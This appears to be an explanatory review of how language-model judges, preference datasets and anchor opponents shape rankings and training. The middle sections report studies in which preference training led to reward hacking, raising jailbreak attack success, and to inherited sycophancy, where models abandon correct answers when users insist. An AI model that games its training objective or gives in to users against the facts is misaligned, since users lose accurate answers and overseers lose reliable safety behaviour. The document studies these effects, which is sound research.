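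Changing an AI judge's sampling temperature changes the win probabilities but not the candidates. If the judge answers with a single token, "A" or "B", sampling at temperature T divides the log-odds of every verdict by T. When the verdicts fit the Bradley-Terry model, this also divides every score gap by T, so the candidates' ranking stays the same.

When they don't fit, the order can change. Suppose one AI judge has the same win probabilities as the population in the example. Lowering its temperature to 0.5 turns 60%, 55% and 70% into 69%, 60% and 84%, so C's share must exceed 44% rather than 40% for B to win. In the first table, writing the answers at temperature 0.5 gave C a share of 42.9%, which put B ahead. If the judge's temperature is also 0.5, that share is too small for B to win, and A leads again. At temperature zero, the judge's verdicts have the same effect as majority labels,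 which turn the average win rate into the Copeland rule.

Real judges seem fairly stable on average when temperature changes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, repeatedly asked language models which of two states of the world they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a famous athlete setting a new record. They then fitted a score to each outcome using a model closely related to Bradley-Terry. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the scores at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. The number of times they asked each question affected GPT-4o's scores more than temperature did.

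A correlation of 0.99 across many outcomes suggests that the overall scale changes little, but two closely ranked outcomes could still swap places. The models were also stating preferences about the world, and might behave differently when grading answers. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tested a judge that scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The typical spread among the five scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, while the rank correlation between the average scores and the intended levels stayed near 0.88. However, the answers came from three widely separated levels, which makes their order easy to preserve.

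Single verdicts are much less stable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarizes experiments in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Averages can still be stable at that level of repeatability. A judge that picks the same answer 82% of the time repeats its previous verdict only about 70% of the time, but if it votes ten times, there is about a 98% chance that at least six votes go to that answer.

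A judge that uses greedy decoding gives repeatable verdicts, but those verdicts can still be inconsistent with each other. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often two judges contradicted themselves on a pair and how far their verdicts departed from any consistent ranking. Both measures hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. For the larger judge on difficult questions, the contradiction rate went from 0.405 to 0.415. Random sampling therefore explains little of these judges' inconsistency, and lowering the temperature wouldn't remove it.

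### The temperature at which a model is tested

The test temperature changes the candidates. This effect is easiest to see in tests with answer keys, because no judge or opponent influences the score. In *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025), however, switching between greedy decoding and each model's default settings changed no model's score by more than two of 1,140 programming tasks.

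Some models are far more sensitive to temperature than others. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) compared greedy decoding with sampling at a temperature of 0.6 on mathematics problems. Average scores for versions of Qwen2.5-Math differed by at most 1.7 points between the two settings, but those for DeepSeek-R1-Distill differed by 12 to 18 points, because greedy decoding tended to make that model repeat itself endlessly. On a pairwise leaderboard, a model that broke down like this would fall in the ranking and also become an easier opponent for the other models.

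*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) compared greedy answers with 16 sampled answers per prompt. It used two benchmarks with AI judges, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, as well as tests with answer keys. According to *Multi-LLM Orchestration*, the overall finding was that greedy decoding often does better than a single sampled answer. A leaderboard that tests some models with greedy decoding and others at their default settings could therefore favor the first group.

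Temperature can also change a comparison between training methods. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries at test temperatures of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. As the temperature fell, direct preference optimization did better against the other methods and PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for training with a reward model, did worse. The researchers suspect this decline occurred because PPO was trained on answers sampled at temperature 1. Their own method stayed ahead of both at every temperature.

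The effect of temperature depended on the task. When Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models trained for helpful dialogue, the methods ranked in the same order at all three temperatures.

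## How do the models and pairs in a preference dataset change what is learned?

Temperature changes the answers that one model writes. Engineers who build a preference dataset also decide which models write the answers and which answers to compare. They can use only the model they are training or include others. They can pair answers at random, match the best with the worst, or aim for a particular gap in quality. Experiments show that these decisions can change how the trained model behaves.

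### From one writer to many

Early preference datasets compared pairs of answers from a single model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes training a reward model on such pairs, many of them so similar that neither answer was clearly right. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI collected rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt and used every pair in each ranking, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so some prompts would have counted six times as much as others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that OpenAI prevented this by averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs. Averaging does not balance the ideas within a prompt's answers.

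Anthropic mainly used one model, with 52 billion parameters, to write the answers in the harmlessness part of its HH-RLHF dataset, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *More is Less*. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta took the two answers in each pair from different versions of its model and varied the temperature. It also gathered new comparisons with the latest version before each round of training, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the answers change.

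*UltraFeedback* (2023) took four answers per prompt from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 rate them. For the detailed ratings, GPT-4 was shown all four answers at once. This was meant to keep the ratings consistent, but it also meant that an answer's rating could depend on the other three. For questions about images, Meta drew answers from a pool of the best recent models, which it updated weekly, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

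### Recent recipes

Some recent recipes are designed to produce varied candidates. In *TaP* (2025), 65 models answer each prompt, which would give 2,080 pairs to judge. The recipe sorts the answers into five clusters and keeps one from each, always including GPT-4's answer. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) uses five answers per prompt, written at different temperatures by models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, so that the answers vary in quality.

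Other recipes use just two models to generate answers and no judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is very good. The researchers always labelled a small model's answer as better than an even smaller model's. Training the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on these pairs gave an average score 0.4 points higher than training it on its official data, which strong models had helped create. Even when the preferred answers came from a model that scored 11.4 points below Tülu, training raised Tülu's average by 2.1 points.

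The developers of the open model Olmo 3 found that the contrast between preferred and rejected answers mattered more than the answers' quality. They tried replacing the models that wrote the answers in their previous dataset with better ones, but this brought no improvement. *Olmo 3* (2025) suggests that all the answers had become so good that the preferred and rejected ones no longer differed enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the final mixture. In 125,000 pairs, an answer by the large model Qwen3-32B is automatically preferred to one by the tiny Qwen3-0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those of 23 models. A further 10,000 pairs cover longer conversations.

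Using the same two models to generate every pair of responses doesn't always work. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports tests on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which initially averaged 40.2% on seven benchmarks. Training it on a dataset with responses from many models raised this average by 3.2 points, but training it on responses from Qwen3-32B paired with ones from Qwen3-0.6B raised it by less than 0.2 points.

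### Which answers to pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, used only answers from the model being trained and varied how they were paired. The usual method, as in the InCo-DPO experiments, pairs the highest-scoring of five answers with the lowest. Sampling more answers improves the best one but didn't reliably improve the trained model. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way with direct preference optimization (DPO), its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

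They then sampled 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards. They kept seven answers from each set: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. Seven answers form 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets, one for each kind of pair. They trained four models separately on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

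Pairing μ + 2σ with μ − 2σ performed best in most cases. Training on this pairing raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 23.8% to 48.2%. The researchers also tested 11 of the pairings on that model with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected answer | Win rate when the preferred answer is the highest-scoring | Win rate when the preferred answer is near μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% | 39.4% |
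| Near μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Near μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Near μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Near μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Near μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

The model learned little from pairs whose scores were too close, and using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one lowered its win rate. With 805 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of nearly 2 points, and each comes from a single training run. The table therefore can't show whether μ − 2σ is better than μ − σ, but the drops of 7 and 11 points with the lowest-scoring answer are much harder to attribute to chance.

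Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme pairs cause overfitting. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n rewards grows roughly as 2σ√(2 ln n), and they argue that the model learns little from pairs with a large gap. This calculation is only indirect support, because DPO uses only which answer won, not the reward model's scores. Their training records are better evidence, because pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked but not the best model.

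The researchers propose using the highest-scoring of all n answers as the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one. As n rose from 5 to 200, all four models improved, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly at the end. The researchers use the lowest of five to approximate μ − 2σ. If rewards are normally distributed, it is only 1.16σ below the mean on average, but the table suggests that a rejected answer near μ − σ works almost as well.

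Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got good results from the pairing that had failed in those tests. They collected one answer per prompt from each of 30 models, paired the answers in different ways, and trained a chatbot and a reward model on each resulting dataset. Some of their results are below, as gains in percentage points over the starting model.

| How the pair was chosen | Chatbot's average gain on four benchmarks | Reward model's gain |
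|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against a random one of the other three | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Two answers that both seem likely to be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest gap that seems plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-32B against Qwen3-0.6B | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Both studies found that pairs of similarly good answers make poor training data. They may disagree about using the worst answer because they chose it from different sets. The worst of 30 models' answers could be an ordinary answer from a weak model, while the worst of 400 answers from one model is more likely to be a rare failure. A set of 30 answers is also close in size to the 20 samples at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best with the usual recipe. Nobody has tested these explanations directly.

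The last row shows that which dataset is best depends on its purpose. The two Qwen models produced the best chatbot but the worst reward model, and their advantage disappeared when Melikidze and colleagues replaced DPO with two related training methods. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the answers.

### What happened to safety

*More is Less* compared datasets by how well they taught models to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the same 10,000 safety-related prompts each time. They sent each model 100 harmful requests designed to test its safeguards. GPT-4o graded the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The last column shows the average result across the six models.

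| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | What decided the winner | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | Reward model | 14% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% |
| Best from six similar-sized models | Worst from six similar-sized models | Reward model | 28% |
| From the original dataset | From the original dataset | Human annotators | 26% |
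| GPT-4o's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 54% |
| A larger model's | Model's own | Fixed rule | 55% |
| Human-preferred answer from the original dataset | Model's own | Fixed rule | 57% |

Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest attack rate for all six models. The choice of dataset changed each model's average on general tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than about two points.

The biggest differences in the table follow the labelling rule more closely than the number of writers. In the last three rows, the outside answer always wins, even when the model's own answer is safer. When a reward model picked the winner, bringing in other writers raised the attack rate by only 8 to 14 points. On a cruder measure, which searches responses for keywords, attacks succeeded less often with the pool of 11 models (36% on average) than with the model's own answers (54%). There is therefore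 much better evidence against always preferring a stronger model's answer than against using several writers.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to *reward hacking*, meeting a training objective through an unintended shortcut. If GPT-4o writes every preferred answer, a model can satisfy the objective by learning to sound like GPT-4o. As evidence, they found that a simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's preferred answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly, and that training loss fell to nearly zero within the first few steps. A model's own best and worst answers overlapped much more. Across all datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate.

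The researchers could not identify the shortcut. The attack rate, originally 51%, was 49% when they matched the average lengths of preferred and rejected answers, 60% when they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. Either some other difference mattered, or the separability was a side effect of a labelling rule that ignored safety.

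### When the score identifies the writer

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why differences between writers matter. Suppose one model writes every preferred answer and gives answer y with probability C(y), while another writes every rejected answer and gives y with probability R(y). If the data contain a pair y and z, the chance that y is the preferred answer is

C(y)R(z) / (C(y)R(z) + C(z)R(y))

This equals σ(r(y) − r(z)) when each answer's score is

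r(y) = ln(C(y)/R(y))

The Bradley-Terry model therefore fits these pairs perfectly, but an answer's score measures only how much more typical it is of the first writer than of the second. Quality affects the score only by making an answer more typical of one writer than the other.

For example, suppose the first writer includes a flattering remark in 30% of answers and the second in 3%, and they are otherwise identical. An answer with flattery then scores about 2.6 higher than one without. With β = 1, training would multiply the odds of flattery by about 14, even if no annotator had expressed a view on flattery.

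Blank and colleagues found this kind of effect in Olmo 3's data. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer to a factual question when the user insists it is wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 12% of the time before preference training and 35% of the time after training on the pairs in which Qwen3-32B always beats Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers instead trained it on the same prompts and answers with the labels swapped, so that Qwen3-0.6B always won, the rate was 0.6%.

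Qwen3-32B gives in to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained models on responses from 15 pairs of writer models and calculated this ratio for each pair. The logarithm of the ratio explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. The two writers in a pair differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that this trait was passed on by itself.

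Inspecting the examples would not have revealed the problem, because a search of the full dataset found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none in which the model wrongly backed down. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half the effect of the full dataset. With 23 models in the pool, any one model's trait is less likely to distinguish nearly all the winning responses from nearly all the losing ones.

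### When outside answers help

The InCo-DPO experiments, described in the previous section, also compared training on pairs of a model's own answers with training on pairs from another model. A lightly trained Mistral model improved much more from the far larger Qwen2.5-72B's answers than from its own. Wang and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar text harms such a model less, so the higher quality of the outside answers matters more.

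Models that had already received more training did better when trained on their own answers, usually by a small margin. On AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-2-9B-it scored 68.4% with its own answers and 65.8% with Qwen's, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 48.1% and 46.9%. But the choice of outside model could matter a lot, as Gemma scored only 57.2% with Athene-70B's answers.

Gemma did best with the mixed answers described earlier, reaching 71.9% when Qwen wrote the opening words and 70.1% when Athene did. These tests didn't measure safety, so they don't contradict *More is Less*. They do show that outside answers can be useful when the labels in a pair don't simply reflect which model wrote each answer.

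### Distortion: how much can the average user lose?

In most of these experiments, a fixed rule or a single automated judge decided which answer was better. When many people vote, they disagree, and the choice of pairs can determine whose preferences count. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang calculate how badly the average user could fare as a result.

They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1. A user who values x at u(x) and y at u(y) prefers x with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The *distortion* of a training method is the worst case, over all possible groups of users, of

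highest average value any allowed model could provide / average value the trained model provides

A distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the value they could have had.

If a user picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time, s is about 4.6. With many possible answers and one comparison per user, no method can then guarantee a distortion below 2.34, because votes contain too little information about how strongly people feel. The worst case for standard reward learning and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, also depends on which answers annotators see.

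| How the compared answers are drawn | Must the model stay close to its starting version? | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, from any one distribution | No | Above 2.34 and at most 5.5 when s is 4.6 |
| Independently, from a distribution unlike the starting model's | Yes | Can grow exponentially with s |
| Independently, from the starting model | Yes | Unknown, but above 2.34 when s is 4.6 |
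| In pairs chosen by any pattern | No | Unlimited for any s |

An example based on their proof shows how the second row arises. Suppose 96% of users value answer A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. With s at 4.6, A beats B 70% of the time. But B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, because the 4% who value B almost always choose it over C. If C makes up more than about 98% of the compared answers, the fit scores B above A.

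This does no harm if the model can switch to C, which has the highest score and the highest average value. But if the starting model almost never writes C, and the trained model must stay close to it, training can only shift the model between A and B. It shifts the model toward B, whose average value is about a fifth of A's. If s is 10, the same construction can make A more than 600 times as valuable as B.

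The last row covers datasets where the choice of one answer affects which answer it faces. This can reverse the ranking of A and B in the earlier example, where A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% and B beats C 70%. If annotators compare only A with C and B with C, the fit matches both percentages exactly and puts B 112 points above A. If they compare only A with B and A with C, it puts A 70 points above B.

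Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss can be unlimited by constructing a long chain of answers for three equally large groups of users. Each new answer is worthless to the group that liked the previous one most, and slightly better for the other two groups. It therefore beats the previous answer, but its average value is lower. If annotators compare almost only neighboring answers, the last answer gets the highest score, and a long enough chain can bring its average value arbitrarily close to zero.

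These worst cases rely on extreme constructions. The 600-fold loss requires users who would pick a worthless answer over a perfect one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. When s is 4.6, even halving the average value takes a chain of 12 answers. The analysis also assumes unlimited votes, considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the fit can score every answer independently. In datasets labelled by a single reward model, training that model may already have settled much of the disagreement, so the theory applies more directly to the human votes it was trained on.

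The third row is the closest to training a model on comparisons among its own answers. Using a model's own answers rules out the mismatch in the A, B, C example, but nobody has proved how large the distortion can still be in the worst case. Pairing the best answer with the worst also breaks the assumption that answers are drawn independently.

Collecting more than one comparison from each annotator could help. Halpern and colleagues summarize results showing that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator reveal how preferences are distributed across the population, which one can't do. Another option is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win at least half of its comparisons against every allowed alternative. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds 2.34 when s is 4.6, however the pairs are drawn. That guarantee applies to the average over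 all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that it doesn't extend to particular groups of users.

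## How much does a single reference opponent affect a ranking?

Many benchmarks with AI judges compare every model with the same fixed opponent, the anchor, and rank the models by how often they beat it. The choice of anchor can change the ranking in two ways. If the judge's preferences don't fit a single scale, different models do best against different anchors. And if the anchor is much stronger or weaker than the models being ranked, they lose or win nearly every comparison, which leaves little evidence about their order.

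### What an anchor saves

*AlpacaEval* originally used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as its anchor and switched to GPT-4 Turbo in version 2. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from real conversations. Arena-Hard's anchor is GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4 that Arena described as a strong baseline.

Comparing n models in every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments per prompt, while comparing each with an outside anchor takes n. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists results for 72 models on 500 prompts. A benchmark of that size needs 36,000 judgments with an anchor and 1,278,000 with all pairs. Adding a 73rd model takes 500 more judgments with an anchor and 36,000 more without one.

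The drawback is that only results against the anchor affect the ranking. In the earlier example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55%, and B beats C 70%, so each choice of anchor gives a different ranking.

| Anchor | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 45%, B 40% | A, C, B |
| B | A 60%, C 30% | A, B, C |
| C | B 70%, A 55% | B, A, C |

The groups of judges in this example could also be groups of prompts on a benchmark, with A's answer best on some and B's best on others. A single AI judge could therefore produce all three rankings even if its preferences within each prompt are consistent.

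### How often do AI judges contradict themselves?

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for cycles (intransitivity) in AI judges' preferences. They used AlpacaEval's prompts and answers from 20 models, with GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave each answer.

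In tests on several sets of three models, a judge compared each pair, and its three verdicts sometimes contradicted each other. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of prompts when the models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts in every case.

These rates depend on how the researchers treated near-ties. They counted any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie, and required that if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Even a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly can break this rule. If it prefers A to B and B to C 52% of the time each, it will prefer A to C 54% of the time, which is outside the range for a tie. Without the tie rule, the rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.25–2.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

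Xu and colleagues also developed a measure of *soft* non-transitivity, which needs no cutoff. Let s(A, C) be the log-odds that A beats C. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the other two pairs predict the result of A against B:

predicted P(A beats B) = σ(s(A, C) − s(B, C))

The researchers made this prediction for each of the three pairs and measured its distance from the judge's actual preference. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal, and averaged the three distances.

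The researchers applied the same idea to the models' overall win rates. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The average divergence over all sets of three models was 0.0004, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 2 or 3 percentage points between predicted and actual win rates. The overall win rates contained no cycles, but one appeared when the researchers used a single judgment per pair with the answers in random order.

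*ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but that is the share of answers that belong to any group connected by a cycle. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best. Only one of the 21 comparisons contradicts the ranking, but it links all seven answers in a cycle, so the rate is 100%. Yu and colleagues also trained a smaller judge on data with the inconsistent preferences removed. Its rate fell from 64% to 50%, but its agreement with human verdicts rose by only 0.6%.

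### The order in which the judge sees the answers

Much of the inconsistency Xu and colleagues found was related to *position bias*, a judge's tendency to favor an answer because it comes first or second. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three preferences on more than 96% of prompts.

GPT-4 Turbo was steadier. On the set of three similar models, all three of its preferences stayed the same after the swap on 217 of the 805 prompts, and only one of those prompts produced a contradiction. The other 588 prompts produced 67 contradictions. Position bias is a likely cause, but answers of nearly equal quality would also cause both unstable verdicts and contradictions. Xu and colleagues argue that the judge's own criteria must contribute too, because some contradictions remained on prompts where order made no difference, though only one prompt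 supports that argument for this set of models.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders, instead of choosing one order at random, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's contradictions by 17% to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5 Turbo's contradictions, because two opposite, biased verdicts average to a near-tie. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to explain its reasoning before deciding made it less sensitive to order, but the number of prompts with contradictions on the three similar models rose from 68 to 153.

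### Does comparing every pair help?

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only four models kept the same rank with every anchor, and on average, two anchors gave the same rank to 61% of the models. Exact agreement is a demanding standard, since one swap between neighbors changes the rank of two models. Some of this movement could occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, as the A, B, C example shows, so it isn't all evidence of intransitive judgments.

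The researchers then compared every pair of models, fitted Bradley-Terry scores, and checked the ranking against Arena's human votes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Comparing all pairs raised τ from 0.821 to 0.863 when both methods adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the number ordered differently from the human ranking fell from about 17 to about 13. Spearman's correlation, another common measure, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%.

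| | One anchor | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment for length | 35 wrong | 30 wrong |
| Adjusted for length | 17 wrong | 13 wrong |

Replacing the anchor corrected four or five pairs, while adjusting for length corrected 17 or 18. An operator with a limited budget should probably adjust for length first.

Comparing all pairs of 20 models takes 190 matchups, while comparing each model with an anchor chosen from among them takes 19. Xu and colleagues proposed *Swiss-wise iterative matchmaking*, which takes 65. It adds models to the ranking one at a time. Each new model is compared first with a random model already in the ranking, then repeatedly with whichever remaining model has the closest score, and the scores are refitted after each matchup. The number of opponents per new model grows with the logarithm of the ranking's size. Without length adjustment, this method agreed with Arena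 almost as well as comparing all pairs. However, models no longer face the same mix of opponents, so the scores may not follow average win rates.

A single well-chosen anchor can also work nearly as well as comparing all pairs of models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's prompts. With GPT-4o as judge, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking was 0.953 using GPT-4-0314 as the anchor and 0.944 using all pairs. With the weaker judge Qwen2.5-72B, the correlation was 0.721 using the anchor and 0.841 using all pairs. For a fixed number of judgments, using more prompts gave better results than using more opponents per prompt.

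These high correlations depend on including models of very different strengths. Agreement fell sharply for nearly all the methods when Gao and colleagues compared only models with similar Arena ratings.

### Anchors that are too strong or too weak

A poor anchor can make a ranking unreliable even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Suppose two models have scores of 0 and 0.2, a gap of about 35 points on the chess-like scale. The table shows how well 500 prompts per model distinguish them, assuming all results are independent.

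| Anchor's score | The two win rates | Gap in percentage points | Gap in standard errors | Prompts per model needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% and 55.0% | 5.0 | 1.6 | 500 |
| −1 | 73.1% and 76.9% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 670 |
| −2 | 88.1% and 90.0% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1,300 |
| −4 | 98.2% and 98.5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7,800 |

Near a win rate of p, a small difference d between scores changes the win rate by about d × p(1 − p). As p approaches 0 or 1, this change shrinks faster than the standard error, which is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), so the difference becomes harder to detect. This happens whether the anchor is far too strong or far too weak.

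More prompts can solve this problem, but they can't remove a disagreement between anchors that comes from the preferences themselves. Even the best anchor here is less efficient than comparing the two models directly. On 500 prompts, a direct comparison needs half as many judgments as using an anchor, and its expected result is 2.2 standard errors from an even split.

### Testing 22 anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* measured the effect on Arena-Hard-v2.0, which has 750 prompts. It used each of 22 models as the anchor and repeated the experiment with five judges. For each anchor, it compared the resulting ranking with the same judge's all-pairs ranking and with Arena's human ranking. These are some of the Kendall's τ values with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

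| Anchor | Agreement with all-pairs ranking | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| o3, the strongest model | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model | 0.827 | 0.448 |
| Average of all 22 anchors | 0.901 | 0.480 |
| No anchor, all pairs compared | – | 0.495 |

With OpenAI's o3 as the anchor, 66% of model pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking, compared with 76% with Gemma as the anchor. o3 was the worst anchor for all five judges, measured against either the all-pairs ranking or the human one, so its poor result is unlikely to be due to chance.

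The evidence against weak anchors is more mixed. Maverick was nearly as low as o3, which was last in the first column, but its agreement with the human ranking was only slightly below average. It was an above-average anchor for two of the other judges, which may have ranked Maverick higher. In a repeat of the experiment with 11 models on AlpacaEval, the old and weak Falcon 40B was by far the worst anchor. Its agreement with the all-pairs ranking was 0.600, compared with 0.964 for the two best anchors.

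Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried each of their 18 models as the anchor. For most of the strong judges, anchors with higher Arena ratings gave rankings that agreed less with Arena.

### Is the anchor as important as the judge?

Developers usually put much more effort into choosing a judge than an anchor. In the 22-anchor study, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.181 to 0.305 in agreement with the human ranking, depending on the judge. The best and worst judges differed by 0.181 with all pairs compared.

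This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's importance, because the best and worst of 22 options will usually be further apart than the best and worst of five, even if both kinds of choice matter equally. The standard deviation, which is less sensitive to the number of options, was between 0.04 and 0.07 across anchors and about 0.07 across judges. A typical change of anchor therefore matters about as much as a typical change of judge, or slightly less.

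But operators don't choose anchors at random. They often pick a leading model because it seems a natural standard. In this study, that was the worst choice. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking from a random anchor had an average correlation of 0.92 with the all-pairs ranking, compared with 0.82 when o3 was the anchor.

### How many prompts are enough?

On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. With o3 as the anchor, those prompts could separate the other models only by how badly they lost. A prompt is *informative* about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor, on a five-level scale from a clear loss to a clear win. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the highest of the 22 anchors. Anchors with more informative prompts tended to produce rankings closer to the all-pairs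 ranking.

Win-or-lose verdicts would limit this further. If the judge's preferences are transitive and a share p of the models beat the anchor on a prompt, the chance that two randomly chosen models get different verdicts is about 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed one half.

The researchers also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs to show that one model is better than another. They used a sign test, which counts how often each model gets the better verdict and ignores prompts where the verdicts are equal. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

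| How often the better model does better on informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with o3 Mini as anchor | Total with o3 as anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Arena-Hard-v2.0's 750 prompts are enough to detect the two larger differences but not the smallest, even with the most informative anchor. At an informative rate of 54%, a test that also considers how far apart the verdicts are would reduce the number of prompts needed from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than 750.

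As prompts were added, the average anchor's ranking agreed more with the human ranking, and at around 600 prompts it agreed about as well as the all-pairs ranking did. With o3 as the anchor, agreement was still far lower at 750 prompts. Having fewer informative prompts probably doesn't fully explain this, because 45% of 750 prompts is as many informative prompts as 61% of about 550. The models that do best against o3 may also differ from those that do best against the other models, and adding prompts wouldn't change that.

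### Choosing an anchor

The 22-anchor study recommends avoiding an outside anchor when there is a better option. A researcher testing a new training method can compare it directly with the method it is meant to improve. With three models, comparing every pair takes three judgments per prompt, the same number as comparing each model with an outside anchor. With more models, a researcher who only cares about certain matchups can run just those.

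For a full leaderboard, the researchers recommend using a model from the middle of the ranking as the anchor. Operators can use existing leaderboards to rule out the strongest and weakest candidates, then run a small trial. With ten prompts and at least three models, the trial's estimates of how informative each anchor is had a correlation above 0.86 with the figures from the full benchmark. The researchers also recommend publishing the anchor's informative rate with the results. As stronger models join the leaderboard, its middle shifts, so a good anchor becomes a poor one.

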